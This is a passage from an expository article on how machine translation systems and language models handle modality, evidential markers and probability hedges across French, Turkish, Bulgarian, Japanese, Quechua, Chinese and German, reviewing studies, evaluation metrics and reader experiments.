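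"The president is ill" gets the time right, but the newspaper now presents the illness as fact. "The president is reportedly ill" also refers to the present and shows that the claim comes from someone else. "The president may be ill" keeps some uncertainty but omits that anyone has reported the illness, so a reader might think that the journalist is speculating.

The linguist Agnès Celle, whose work Mortelmans discusses, thinks even "reportedly" is an imperfect translation of the French conditional. She argues that the conditional implies doubt about whether the source can be trusted, while "reportedly" casts no doubt on the claim. Mortelmans agrees that the conditional lends itself to doubt, but thinks Celle goes too far in treating doubt as part of the form. If Mortelmans is right, "reportedly" is a good default, and a translator needs more sceptical wording only when the rest of the article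 is sceptical.

Celle also found that English writers usually prefer a plain statement where French has this conditional. *Les énoncés au conditionnel 'journalistique'* concludes instead that the most frequent translations take account of a source, whether or not the text names one. If Celle is right, the training data for machine translation will contain many sentence pairs in which *serait* corresponds to "is", and a system that omits the reportative meaning will be reproducing those examples accurately.

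Even a system that has learned the reporting use can fail to produce it. Suppose that it gives these probabilities to five translations (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Translation | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The president would be ill | 0.35 |
| The president is ill | 0.25 |
| The president is reportedly ill | 0.15 |
| The president is said to be ill | 0.15 |
| The president is ill, according to reports | 0.10 |

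The three versions that mark the claim as reported have a total probability of 0.40, more than either "would be ill" or "is ill". But each one is less likely than "would be ill", so a program that picks the single most likely translation will write "The president would be ill".

The correct translation can depend on the surrounding text. A preceding sentence about rumours at the palace should make the reporting versions more likely, provided the system receives that sentence too. In *Le président serait malade s'il buvait cette eau*, "would be ill" is right because the sentence supplies the condition. In a question, the conditional can express a guess, so *Il n'est pas venu : serait-il malade ?* means "He didn't come. Could he be ill?" *Selon Le Monde, le président serait malade* is best translated as "According to *Le Monde*, the president is ill", although the plain "is" was a mistake in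 the isolated sentence. "According to" already marks the report, and Mortelmans notes that adding "reportedly" to it sounds odd in English.

### From hand-written rules to tree-grafting

Before neural systems, researchers tried to give machine translation explicit information about modality. In 1994 Sigurd and Gawrońska described how a system built on hand-written rules could translate a modal better by switching to another construction, such as the passive. In 2005 Murata and colleagues found that several Japanese-to-English systems often wrongly translated the present tense as a progressive, as in "is going" for "goes". The researchers trained a separate classifier for modal constructions. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (Baker, Bloodgood and colleagues, 2015) summarises both studies and contrasts the Japanese work with its own approach, which made modality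 part of the translation system.

They built that Urdu-to-English system during an eight-week workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2009. They began with a modality lexicon, which *A Modality Lexicon and its use in Automatic Tagging* (Baker, Bloodgood and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. The lexicon started from about 150 English words and phrases, such as "should", "able", "likely" and "try", and recorded the kind of modality each expresses and the grammatical patterns it occurs in. A tagger, a program that labels words, then used the lexicon to mark words that express modality and the events they apply to. In "we can not hand over Dr. Khan", it marks "can" as expressing ability, "not" as negation, and "hand" as what "we" are not able to do.

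The researchers checked 249 tagged sentences by hand and judged 215 of the tags, or 86.3%, to be correct. Accuracy was 92% in a stretch of newswire by native English writers and could be as low as 83% in more complex or non-native text. Some errors came from words with several senses. The lexicon included "attack" because it can mean trying to solve a problem, so the tagger also labelled "Sikhs attacked a train" as an attempt. The 86.3% measures how accurately the program tagged English sentences, not how often modal verbs were translated correctly.

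The next stage was tree-grafting, which worked as follows:

1. A parser drew a grammatical tree for every English sentence in the training data.
2. The tagger marked the modality and negation in those sentences.
3. Another program attached the tags to the trees. If the tagged words formed a complete phrase, it added the tag to the phrase's label. If they were only part of a phrase, it inserted a new branch for them. If they straddled two phrases, it left the tree alone.
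4. The system learned translation rules from the labelled English trees and the Urdu sentences aligned with them.

These rules contained slots for other phrases. In the simplest version of the system, any phrase could fill any slot. With grammatical labels, a slot might accept only a verb phrase, and with grafted tags it might accept only a verb for an action that someone is unable to carry out. The labels ruled out some combinations that made no sense in English.

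Grammatical labels brought the largest improvement. Adding modality and negation tags raised the BLEU score by a further 0.3 points. BLEU measures, on a 100-point scale, how many word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text. The best system without grammatical labels had scored 22.9. The gain from modality and negation tags was statistically significant, although there was only about one such tag for every three test sentences. Tags for names of people and places were ten times as common but added only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

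One published example shows how serious modality errors could be at the time. The Urdu text was about an atom bomb that Pakistan had tested in May 1998. The earlier system wrote "the nuclear bomb in 1998 that Pakistan may experience", turning the month into a modal verb and a past test into a possible attack. The later system put "May" next to "1998" but still wrote "experience" instead of "experiment".

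It is hard to tell from the 0.3 points whether the system translated hedges any better. Baker and colleagues left a detailed manual check of modality in the translations to future work. Their scheme also covered much more than certainty, including success, effort, intention and desire. It had only two levels of belief, firm and less than firm, and they left hearsay to other projects. In "He might be able to go to NY", annotators marked the ability and ignored "might", because they did not have time to mark one modality inside another.

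### Telling "could" from "will"

Neural systems learn from sentence pairs without a modality lexicon, and developers judge them largely with metrics, programs that score translations automatically. If a metric scores "will" as highly as "could", developers who rely on it won't notice when a new system overstates claims. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents a collection of 36,476 items for testing metrics, some of which contain this error. The items cover 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of translation problem.

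Each item consists of a source sentence, a human reference translation, a good translation and a wrong one. For modality, the researchers looked for German sentences that had a modal verb and whose English reference contained "must", "may", "might" or "could". They produced the good translation with Google Translate, correcting the modal by hand where necessary. For the wrong one, they replaced the modal with one of a different meaning or strength, or deleted it. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent and excluded "may" when it meant permission.

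In one item, the German sentence is *Mit der Einführung dieser Regelung könnte diese Freiheit enden*. The good translation ends with "this freedom could end", the wrong one ends with "this freedom will end", and the reference has "might end". BLEU only counts matching words, so it gives both translations the same score, because they differ only in "could" and "will" and neither word is in the reference. To score the good translation higher, a metric has to treat "could" as close to "might", or compare the translation with the German.

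A metric passes an item if it gives the good translation a higher score than the wrong one. A tie counts as a failure. Amrhein and colleagues summarise the results as

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures),

which is 1 if the metric passes every item, −1 if it fails every item, and 0 if it passes half. A τ of 0.5 therefore means that it passes 75%.

*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the metrics that developers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to WMT, an annual conference where researchers compare translation systems and metrics. The main results don't include a separate score for modality, because they combine it with idioms, ambiguous words and several other problems in a group of 10,489 "other" mistranslations.

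| Metric | τ for "other" mistranslations | Equivalent pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2022 | −0.251 | 37% |
| COMETKiwi, 2022 (best) | 0.637 | 82% |
| Average of 24 metrics, 2022 | 0.331 | 67% |
| GEMBA-MQM, 2023 (uses GPT-4) | 0.127 | 56% |
| MetricX-23-QE-c, 2023 (best) | 0.739 | 87% |
| Average of 33 metrics, 2023 | 0.365 | 68% |

A typical metric thus chose the better translation about two times in three across the whole group, though it may have done better or worse on "could" and "will". The small rise in the average is not good evidence of progress, because the two years had different sets of metrics and about 7% of the ACES items gave different results even for metrics that had not changed. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) reran the test in *ACES* and also found that some metrics submitted in both years had got worse.

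The best metric in each year uses quality estimation, which compares the translation directly with the source and needs no reference. This suits modality well, since the strength of *könnte* is visible in the German source. Many metrics that use a reference give the source too little weight, even when it is part of their input. A good quality score does not by itself show that a translation has kept the original's level of certainty.

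A score also doesn't show which word is wrong. Moghe and colleagues therefore marked the errors in every ACES item and tested whether metrics could find them, using F1, which rewards a metric for finding errors and penalises it for marking correct words. The best result was 26.9 out of 100. The test was strict, because a metric received credit only if it marked exactly the right words, but the result suggests that metrics of that period could not reliably have underlined "will" for an editor to check.

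### Linguistic test suites and large language models

ACES covers many languages in little depth, while other collections submitted to WMT cover fewer languages in more depth. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built one for German and English in 2022, with 19,347 items covering more than 100 linguistic phenomena in 14 categories. In 2023 its developers added translation from English into Russian and more items for English into German. Because many of its phenomena complement those in ACES, Amrhein and colleagues suggest that developers of metrics for German and English consider using both. For modal verbs, the useful figure is the score for each verb form, because an average over 100 phenomena can stay high even if the result for *soll* is wrong every time.

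Large language models appear to judge translations poorly in the ACES results. Moghe and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to score translations from 0 to 100. It used only seven different scores for the entire collection, which produced many ties, and every tie counted as a failure. GEMBA-MQM, a metric that uses GPT-4, did much better when Moghe and colleagues measured the average gap between its scores for good and wrong translations. Part of the apparent weakness therefore came from the scoring method. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, several generations before today's, and judging a translation is a different task from producing one.

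These results cannot show how often a current LLM translates *könnte* as "will", or a German rumour as "should have resigned". The ACES modality items could not measure the second error, because they start from English "must", "may", "might" and "could" and were not designed to test reports with *soll*, *zou* or *serait*. Better models are most likely to keep making errors where the sentence alone doesn't determine the right translation. For example, a model given only *Le président serait malade* has to guess what kind of text it comes from, however good its French is.

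Moghe and colleagues propose using ACES to test translation systems as well as metrics, by checking whether a system gives the good translation a higher probability than the wrong one. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. ACES also draws on public datasets that may be in LLMs' training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

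A test of reported claims could avoid both problems by using freshly written sentences and examining the translations themselves. It could present *Le président serait malade* alone, after a sentence about rumours, with *selon Le Monde* and with an *if*-clause, and do the same for *soll* and *zou*. A system would fail on the last two French versions if it always wrote "reportedly", and on all but the last if it always wrote "would".

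## Machine translation of evidentials

A machine translation system may lose information about the speaker's source when it translates from a language with evidentials. When it translates into one, it has to supply that information, even if the original sentence contains none.

### Out of an evidential language

A system translating the Quechua *parashan=si* can drop the evidential marker *=si* ("It's raining"), translate it as doubt ("It's supposedly raining") or preserve its meaning ("I'm told it's raining").

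Human translators of the same Quechua text have handled its reportative suffix *-si* differently. The Huarochirí manuscript, written by about 1606, records Andean myths, and its narrator uses the suffix throughout them. Bernárdez Sanchís (2020), in *¿Evidencialidad como posible herramienta de manipulación?*, compares translations of a passage in which the deity Cuniraya Huiracocha wanders in rags. Hermann Trimborn's German version repeats *soll*, the verb that German newspapers use for reports. Gerald Taylor's Spanish version opens with *Dicen que* ("They say that") and then mostly tells the story plainly. The Peruvian writer José María Arguedas, whose first language was Quechua, left the marker out of his Spanish version. Training data that included all three would give a system no single equivalent for *-si*.

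A translator can also replace the marker with something that looks similar. In *My Name Is Red*, a character concludes from stories he has heard that dreams in another country served to incriminate people. The Turkish has both *demek ki* ("so", "that means") and an evidential ending, while the English says that dreams "could be manipulated". Üzüm and colleagues say that "could be" adds a sense of probability. English readers may instead take it to mean that people were able to manipulate dreams. In that case the claim is as strong as in the Turkish but no longer looks like the character's own conclusion.

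Information about sources seems to survive better when ordinary words express it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation models for 1,600 languages, includes a small test on 120 paragraphs written in Russian or Spanish. The researchers checked whether ten features survived translation into English, and then from English into the other language. Expressions of evidentiality survived in 80% of cases from Russian and 100% from Spanish, and both figures stayed the same after the second translation. In one example, a Spanish sentence about rumours that the band La Oreja de Van Gogh might split up keeps both "rumours" and "might" in English and Russian.

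These figures don't measure how often machines make mistakes, because the paragraphs were training material for translation systems, not output from the finished models. The percentages are also given without counts, so 80% could mean four cases out of five. But the example shows why words are easier to keep than endings. A translator can hardly leave out "rumours", because the sentence is about them, but an English sentence is complete without any equivalent of *-mIş*.

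### Which forms news and other genres use

How much a lost evidential marker matters depends on what the marker normally does in that kind of text. Simeonova and Arslan counted verb forms in seven written genres in Bulgarian and Turkish, using 19 to 158 sentences per genre.

| Genre | Bulgarian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| News | 15 historical present, 12 indirect, 11 reportative | 25 direct |
| Police reports and minutes | 17 historical present, 12 indirect, 2 reportative, 1 direct | 13 *-mIş-DIR*, 2 *-DIR* |
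| History and general knowledge | 76 historical present | 17 *-mIş-DIR*, 11 direct, 5 *-DIR*, 2 indirect |
| Religious texts | 46 direct | 27 direct, 15 *-DIR*, 2 indirect |
| Modern fiction | 39 direct | 13 direct, 3 *-DIR* |
| Fables | 86 reportative, 4 historical present | 28 indirect, 2 direct |
| Dreams | 84 direct, 11 historical present | 35 direct, 4 indirect |

For Turkish, "direct" means *-DI* and "indirect" means *-mIş*. The historical present, which uses the present tense for past events ("In 1989 the Berlin Wall falls"), has no evidential marking. The Turkish ending *-DIR* is used for general statements. Simeonova and Arslan describe the combination of *-mIş* and *-DIR* as marking an assumption, although police reports and textbooks use it for facts.

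The contrast is sharpest in news. Journalists in both countries mostly write about events they have not seen, yet the Bulgarian sample has no direct forms and the Turkish sample has only direct forms. Simeonova and Arslan suggest that Turkish readers associate indirect forms (*-mIş* in Turkish) with uncertainty more strongly than Bulgarian readers do, so Turkish journalists use the direct form *-DI* to sound authoritative. If *-DI* is simply the unmarked past, as some linguists think, its use in news needs less explanation.

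The news samples contain only six Bulgarian items and two Turkish articles. One of the Turkish articles is a *New York Times* report on the aftermath of an earthquake, so it is very likely a translation from English. Some of the 25 direct forms may therefore show how a translator handled English past tenses. Simeonova and Arslan excluded translated novels from their Bulgarian fiction sample to avoid this problem.

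### Why "reportedly" is not a safe default

To keep evidentials in translation, a developer could make the system add "reportedly" to every indirect or reportative form. In the Bulgarian news sample, this would affect 23 of the 38 verbs. A routine accident report might then say in English that a car reportedly left the road, reportedly hit a tree and reportedly caught fire. English readers would think the newspaper doubted the story, although the Bulgarian journalist had only used the normal forms for news.

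"Reportedly" can also indicate the wrong kind of source. The Bulgarian indirect form, which accounts for 12 of those 23 verbs, covers inference as well as report. A police officer may use it for something they worked out from skid marks rather than heard from someone.

The rule would do the most damage in fables, where almost every verb has a reportative or indirect form. It would also fail when speakers use *-mIş* about themselves. In *My Name Is Red*, a speaker looking back says *Mutluydum, mutluymuşum; şimdi anlıyorum*, which the published translation gives as "I was happy; I know now that I'd been happy." The ending on *mutluymuşum* shows that the speaker has only now realised they had been happy. "I was reportedly happy" would mean that other people had said so.

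Always dropping the marker can also mislead readers. Bulgarian journalists may use the reportative both for an uncontroversial accident and for one side's version of a dispute, and English readers need to be warned when they are reading only one side's version. An English journalist would often write "police said" once and continue in the plain past. To do the same, a system has to translate the article as a whole, so that it can identify which sentences share a source and whether the text already names it.

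### Into an evidential language

In the other direction, a system may have to translate "The minister resigned" into Bulgarian. It can write *podade ostavka* (direct), *e podal ostavka* (indirect) or *podal ostavka* (reportative), and nothing in the English sentence favors any of them. Knowing the genre helps. In the body of a news article, the direct form would be unlike anything in Simeonova and Arslan's sample, although their counts leave out headlines. In a novel, the direct form would be the obvious choice. In a Turkish newspaper, *istifa etti*, with *-DI*, should be acceptable whatever the journalist's source was.

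A translation into Bulgarian can also avoid the choice by using the historical present, as in *podava ostavka*. This tense does not indicate the source of the information, so a system that used it would not have to invent one. It was the most common form in the news sample, but it suits only some kinds of text. In a message to a friend about what happened yesterday, it could sound like historical narration.

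Conventions are least useful for choosing evidentials in private messages. A system whose Turkish training data is mainly news will tend to translate "My cousin got married" with *evlendi*, which can suggest that the writer was at the wedding. *Evlenmiş* would suit a writer who has only just heard about it.

*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Machine Translation into Turkish* compares Google Translate and DeepL and concludes that both fall short on modality and tense, among other things. The choice between *-DI* and *-mIş* involves both modality and tense. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often either system uses the wrong ending.

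### "My mother is cold" in Japanese

One experiment counted missing evidentials in machine translations. Japanese speakers can say *Watashi wa samui*, "I am cold", but they cannot normally say *Haha wa samui* to mean "My mother is cold", because they have no direct access to another person's feelings. Instead, they say *Haha wa samusoo da*, "My mother appears to be cold", or *Haha wa samugatte iru*, "My mother is showing signs of being cold". Without the evidential, a listener may take the sentence to mean "I, your mother, am cold" or "I am cold because of my mother". Novelists can omit the evidential because a narrator can know what every character feels.

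In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) asked two LLMs to translate "My mother is cold" and three similar English sentences. The models were Llama 3, a multilingual model from Meta, and Weblab, which was developed for Japanese. The researchers collected 100 translations of each sentence from each model and classified them by hand.

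| Model and feeling | Evidential form | Other correct phrasing | Evidential missing | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblab, cold | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Weblab, embarrassed | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weblab, lonely | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Weblab, in pain | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 3, cold | 0 | 0 | 69 | 31 |
| Llama 3, embarrassed | 32 | 0 | 39 | 29 |
| Llama 3, lonely | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3, in pain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

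Weblab used an evidential in 137 of its 400 translations and another correct phrasing in 69. Llama 3 used an evidential in only 32 and never used another correct phrasing, even though it generally does much better than Weblab on Japanese tasks.

Gambardella and colleagues trace the difference to how each model splits text into tokens. If a model has no token for a character, it has to represent the character as several bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. This process, called byte fallback, makes the word much less probable. In Llama 3, adjectives such as *samui* ("cold") and *itai* ("painful") take the evidential ending without byte fallback. Adjectives in *-shii*, such as *kanashii* ("sad"), trigger byte fallback when the evidential ending is added, but not in the ungrammatical direct form. This lowers the probability of the correct sentence for a reason unrelated to grammar.

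They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Across all the adjectives, Llama 3's median perplexity was about 37,000 for the correct evidential sentences and 6,900 for the ungrammatical ones, so it was more likely to produce the wrong form. When the researchers kept only adjectives that Llama 3 tokenizes well, the figures fell to 1,300 and 3,900, and the correct form became more likely. Weblab uses a tokenizer designed for English, which handles nearly all Japanese badly. Two thirds of its tokens in the test sentences came from byte fallback, compared with 8% for Llama 3. By this explanation, Weblab does better because its tokenizer handles correct and incorrect forms equally badly.

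The tokenization account fits the perplexity figures better than it fits the translations. *Hazukashii* ("embarrassed") is one of the adjectives that should cause Llama 3 trouble, yet it is the only one for which Llama 3 produced any evidentials. It produced none for *samui* and *itai*, which it tokenizes well. Gambardella and colleagues find the mismatch unsurprising, because the translation test used different prompts and further-trained versions of the models. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of how much Japanese each model was trained on. Weblab's failures with "lonely" and "in pain" suggest that something besides tokenization matters.

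Both models are also several generations old. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, made the same mistake in an example the researchers print, but one example doesn't show how often it did so. Current models may do better.

A grammatical Japanese translation of "My mother is cold" has to indicate how the speaker knows, which the English leaves open. *Samusoo da* suggests that the speaker has seen that she looks cold. If she complained about the cold over the phone, a better translation would say that she says she is cold. Counting evidentials shows whether a model has learned the Japanese rule, but not whether it has chosen the evidential that fits the situation.

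### Does the source's reliability change the verb?

Even when a text names its source, as in "According to the municipality's text alert, the water was cut off," a Turkish translator has to choose a verb ending. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice depends on how trustworthy the source is. They gave 75 native speakers sentences with the last word missing. One began *Belediyenin SMS uyarısına göre sular* ("According to the municipality's text alert, the water"), and its counterpart cited the lady next door. In both cases the speaker got the information from someone else.

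The participants completed 1,500 sentences with trusted sources and 1,500 with less trusted ones. They used *-DI* 727 times and *-mIş* 347 times with trusted sources, compared with *-DI* 548 times and *-mIş* 509 times with less trusted ones. The other answers, just under 30% in each group, had neither ending.

Ten LLMs then completed 200 such sentences under three sets of instructions. The table shows how often the speakers and four of the models chose *-DI*, as a percentage of answers with either ending. The first figure in each pair is for trusted sources and the second for less trusted ones.

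| | Free completion | Told to use the past tense | Choice of two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | 67.7 / 51.8 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 98.5 / 88.9 | 97.9 / 84.5 | 78.9 / 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT-TR | 98.8 / 91.9 | 100 / 97.8 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Orbita-v0.1 | 67.5 / 81.5 | 76.0 / 57.9 | 91.0 / 84.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7 / 89.0 | 88.9 / 92.1 | 81.0 / 77.0 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT moved in the same direction as the speakers every time, but when it had to write the word itself, it used *-DI* far more often than they did. Orbita moved in the opposite direction in free completion. Some models produced almost no usable answers, and one never wrote either ending when it had to supply the word. When the models only had to choose between two forms, most shifted slightly in the expected direction, but none of these shifts remained statistically significant after correction for testing ten models.

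Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, but one of their measures exaggerates it. It counts *-DI* as correct after a trusted source and *-mIş* as correct after a less trusted one. Nine of the ten models score between 50% and 58% when choosing between the two forms, which is close to guessing. But the speakers' own answers would score only 58% (1,236 of 2,131), because Turkish allows both endings in both situations. Gemma-2-9B-IT-TR also scores 58%, and its shift of 16 percentage points matches the speakers' shift. It differs from the speakers in almost always writing *-DI* under the other two sets of instructions. A model's choices between the two forms may also reflect a preference for one letter, since *-DI* was option A and *-mIş* option B.

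None of this involved translation, and the models were fairly small ones with downloadable weights, not the strongest available. The Turkish speakers' answers are at least as useful as the models' for judging translations. They used *-mIş* for about a third of the statements from trusted sources, so a translator cannot infer from the ending alone that the speaker has doubts. They also used *-DI* for about half of the statements from less trusted sources, even though they had not witnessed the events described. A system that always writes *-DI* will therefore rarely mislead anyone when the English sentence contains "according to", but it is riskier when nothing else in the sentence shows where the information came from.

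### Missing and overused markers in Quechua

A system can only learn evidentials from texts that use them normally, and for smaller languages many of the available translations are religious. Bernárdez Sanchís examined two such translations, both by human translators. In selected passages of the Book of Mormon in Cuzco Quechua, he found no examples of the direct marker *-mi*, the reportative *-si* or *-sqa-*, a past-tense ending common in traditional stories. In passages from a Protestant translation of the New Testament into Ayacucho Quechua, he found 177 direct markers, nearly two per verse, but no *-si* and only one *-sqa-* on a verb. The Old Testament passages were similar.

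Bernárdez Sanchís argues that both translations manipulate readers, one by repeatedly marking the text as true and the other by leaving out anything that might raise the question of its truth. Quechua storytellers use the reportative *-si* for events they did not witness, so a reader might expect it in the story of Noah. But religious texts in other languages also tend to avoid the reportative. In Simeonova and Arslan's samples, all 46 verbs from the Bulgarian Bible are direct, and the direct form is also more common in the Turkish religious texts. The longest example Bernárdez Sanchís prints is Paul's own account of being blinded on the road to Damascus, where any Quechua speaker could use *-mi*. Speakers also use *-mi* for emphasis and for facts they have on the best authority, which is how believers regard scripture. The number of markers is harder to explain, since he found nothing like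 it in other kinds of Quechua text.

Whatever the translators intended, a system that learned Quechua mainly from this Bible would probably use *-mi* too often and *-si* hardly at all. A test based on the same Bible would not reveal the problem, because the reference translation would have the same pattern. *Omnilingual MT* uses the Bible to evaluate translation in 1,560 languages, and acknowledges that none of its automatic metrics can adequately judge whether translations into the less common languages are grammatical or natural. Many of these languages have more basic translation problems. The paper estimates that its best model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from only about 440 of them.

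In *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, Court and Elsner (2024) had four LLMs translate 50 Southern Quechua sentences into Spanish, with and without help from a dictionary, a grammar and a collection of translated sentences. They classified two of the models' errors by hand. Their error categories included wrong subjects and wrong tense, aspect or modality, but not evidentials. Annotators could have recorded a lost evidential marker as an omission, but the results would not distinguish it from other omissions.

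Some of the sentences do contain *-mi*. *Awasqay waliqa sumaqmi* means "The skirt that I knitted is pretty", and the reference translation, *la falda que tejí es linda*, has no equivalent of the marker. This is reasonable, because the speaker is asserting something about her own skirt. But a model can therefore ignore *-mi* and still produce a perfect translation. To find out whether models preserve evidentials, researchers would need sentences with *-si*, where leaving out the marker presents hearsay as the speaker's own claim.

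The experiment did reveal a different shift in certainty. One Quechua sentence means "If you practise Quechua, you will speak it well." GPT-4o, given a word-by-word analysis, translated it as "You already knew Quechua, you speak very well", which presents the condition and the prediction as facts. With no help, the same model made 17 errors involving subjects, tense, aspect or modality in the 50 sentences. GPT-3.5, an older model, often invented fluent Spanish sentences unrelated to the original, so those translations can't show how it handles evidentials.

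Such failures still occurred in late 2026. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) includes tests on Moksha, a language spoken in Russia. Without help, an LLM translated "His chin trembled" as "The sun is setting". Only one of its unaided translations was acceptable, compared with 11 when the prompt included output from rule-based language tools and 11 when the LLM could call the tools itself. The error analysis groups modality with polarity and speech acts, and its example for that category is "Father was silent" for "Father began to laugh". So neither this analysis nor the Quechua one gives an error rate for evidentials.

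### Do bilingual readers notice?

Even if systems often get evidentials wrong, bilingual users might catch the mistakes. In one experiment, 36 Turkish-English bilinguals in the United States and South Africa each judged the accuracy of 80 translated sentences, half from Turkish into English and half from English into Turkish. One Turkish sentence, *Suna eski kocasını affetmiş* ("Suna forgave her ex-husband"), had the verb ending for second-hand information. The correct English versions of such sentences included a phrase like "apparently" or "it seemed", which the incorrect versions left out.

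The participants believed that the translations came from a machine. The experimenter had started with Google Translate, but then added or removed evidential phrases and changed Turkish endings to make exactly half of the translations wrong. The results therefore measure how alert readers are rather than how often machine translation fails.

The participants' average score was 32%. The score is the percentage of correct translations that they accepted minus the percentage of incorrect ones that they accepted, so it is not the share of errors they found. Someone who accepts 80% of the correct translations and 48% of the incorrect ones scores 32%, and so does someone who accepts 50% and 18%. Someone who accepts everything scores zero. On average, the participants rated their trust in machine translation at about 65 out of 100.

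Participants did worst with second-hand information translated from Turkish into English. On a scale from −1 to 1, those who had learned English after the age of 12 scored an average of 1.17 lower on these sentences than on first-hand ones. Because the maximum score is 1, their average for second-hand sentences was at most −0.17, so they must have accepted the plain English past more often than the versions with "apparently" or "it seemed".

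This may not be carelessness, since bilinguals usually wrote the plain past too when Tosun and Filipović asked them to translate such sentences. A reader who knows that *affetmiş* can report something quite certain has good reason to object to "It seemed Suna forgave her ex-husband", which counted as correct in the experiment.

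## Whether a translated hedge means the same to its readers

A translator can replace every hedge with its dictionary equivalent and still change how certain a text sounds. Readers of the translation may attach a different probability to a hedge than readers of the original do. They may also be used to more hedging and so notice each hedge less.

### "Likely" in Chinese climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed set of phrases for probability, such as "likely" for anything above 66%. The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so each phrase needs equivalents that readers understand in roughly the same way.

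Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, tested the phrases from the Chinese version of the 2007 IPCC report on 84 students in Jinan, China, and the English ones on 110 students in London. They repeated the study with 105 people in a Jinan park and 80 in Hyde Park. Participants, who did not see the IPCC's definitions, imagined that an expert had used each phrase about a future event and gave it a number from 0 to 100.

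| English phrase | Chinese phrase | IPCC definition | Median, Jinan students | Median, Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | *kěnéng* | above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The typical Chinese reader thus took the Chinese phrases for "likely" and "about as likely as not" both to mean an even chance. British readers also gave less extreme numbers than the IPCC intended, though less so. The London students' answers averaged 32 percentage points from 50%, compared with 20 for the Jinan students. Among park visitors, the averages were 24 for the British and 19 for the Chinese. The British park visitors did worse than the Chinese ones on "very unlikely", and one woman said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

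The report mistranslated "unlikely" into Chinese as *bù kěnéng*, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Jinan students gave the phrase a probability of zero. The report translated "exceptionally unlikely" as *jīhū bù kěnéng*, "almost impossible", so the Chinese scale, taken literally, makes an "unlikely" event less probable than an "exceptionally unlikely" one. Harris and colleagues used a better translation of "unlikely" when they compared the countries.

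The problem with *kěnéng* is less obvious, because it can mean "probable" as well as "possible" and "maybe". In *Do You Mean What You Say?* (2013), Bocklisch, Georg and colleagues found that German and Spanish speakers put their own words for "possible" at 52% and 53%. The Chinese readers may therefore have correctly understood *kěnéng* as "possible", in which case the translators chose too weak a word. Harris and colleagues did not try to separate poor translation from cultural differences. They also doubt that a better word is easy to find, since Chinese speakers came up with fewer probability phrases than English speakers in earlier research.

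Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print numbers next to the words, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", partly to help readers across languages. A survey in 24 countries and 17 languages had shown that people everywhere took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases and made interpretations more similar across languages. Numbers are easy to translate accurately, but a translator can add them only if the author has defined the phrase, and most writers who use "likely" have no particular number in mind.

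### "Virtually certain" in English and German

International accounting standards use terms such as "probable" and "remote" in their rules on what companies must report. Doupnik and Richter's *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (2003) asked accountants to put percentages on these terms. American accountants read them in English, and German-speaking accountants read them in English, in German translation or in both.

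The German speakers who read English make it possible to separate two effects. Comparing them with the Americans keeps the phrase the same and changes the readers. Comparing their answers with those for the German translation keeps the readers' background the same and changes the phrase. "Virtually certain" and its translation *so gut wie sicher* show how the two effects can combine:

| Readers | Phrase | Mean probability |
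|---|---|---|
| American accountants | virtually certain | 91.75% |
| German-speaking accountants | virtually certain | 86.24% |
| German-speaking accountants | *so gut wie sicher* | 91.87% |

Changing the readers lowers the probability by 5.51 percentage points (86.24 − 91.75), and changing the phrase raises it by 5.63 (91.87 − 86.24). These effects almost cancel out, leaving a difference of 0.12 points. A German accountant reading the translation therefore understands nearly the same probability as an American reading the original.

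Other pairs matched less well. The standards' German version translates "assurance" as *Gewissheit* ("certainty"), which German speakers put at 96.73%, much higher than Americans put "assurance". "Seriously in question" became *sehr zweifelhaft* ("very doubtful"), which seemed much less probable to German readers than the English phrase did to Americans. "No longer probable" had three German translations. Two differed significantly from the Americans' reading, but *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* did not, so a better choice of words can sometimes fix the mismatch.

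Doupnik and Richter found that Americans and German speakers interpreted nine of the 16 English phrases differently, and they attribute the differences to language and culture. But the German speakers were reading a foreign language, and people who are unsure of a foreign phrase may choose a less extreme number. That would explain why the German speakers gave "virtually certain" a lower probability than the Americans did and "remote" a higher one, but not why they also rated "assurance" higher. Nationality mattered little, since German, Swiss and Austrian accountants gave similar answers when they read the same German phrases.

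### Differences within a language

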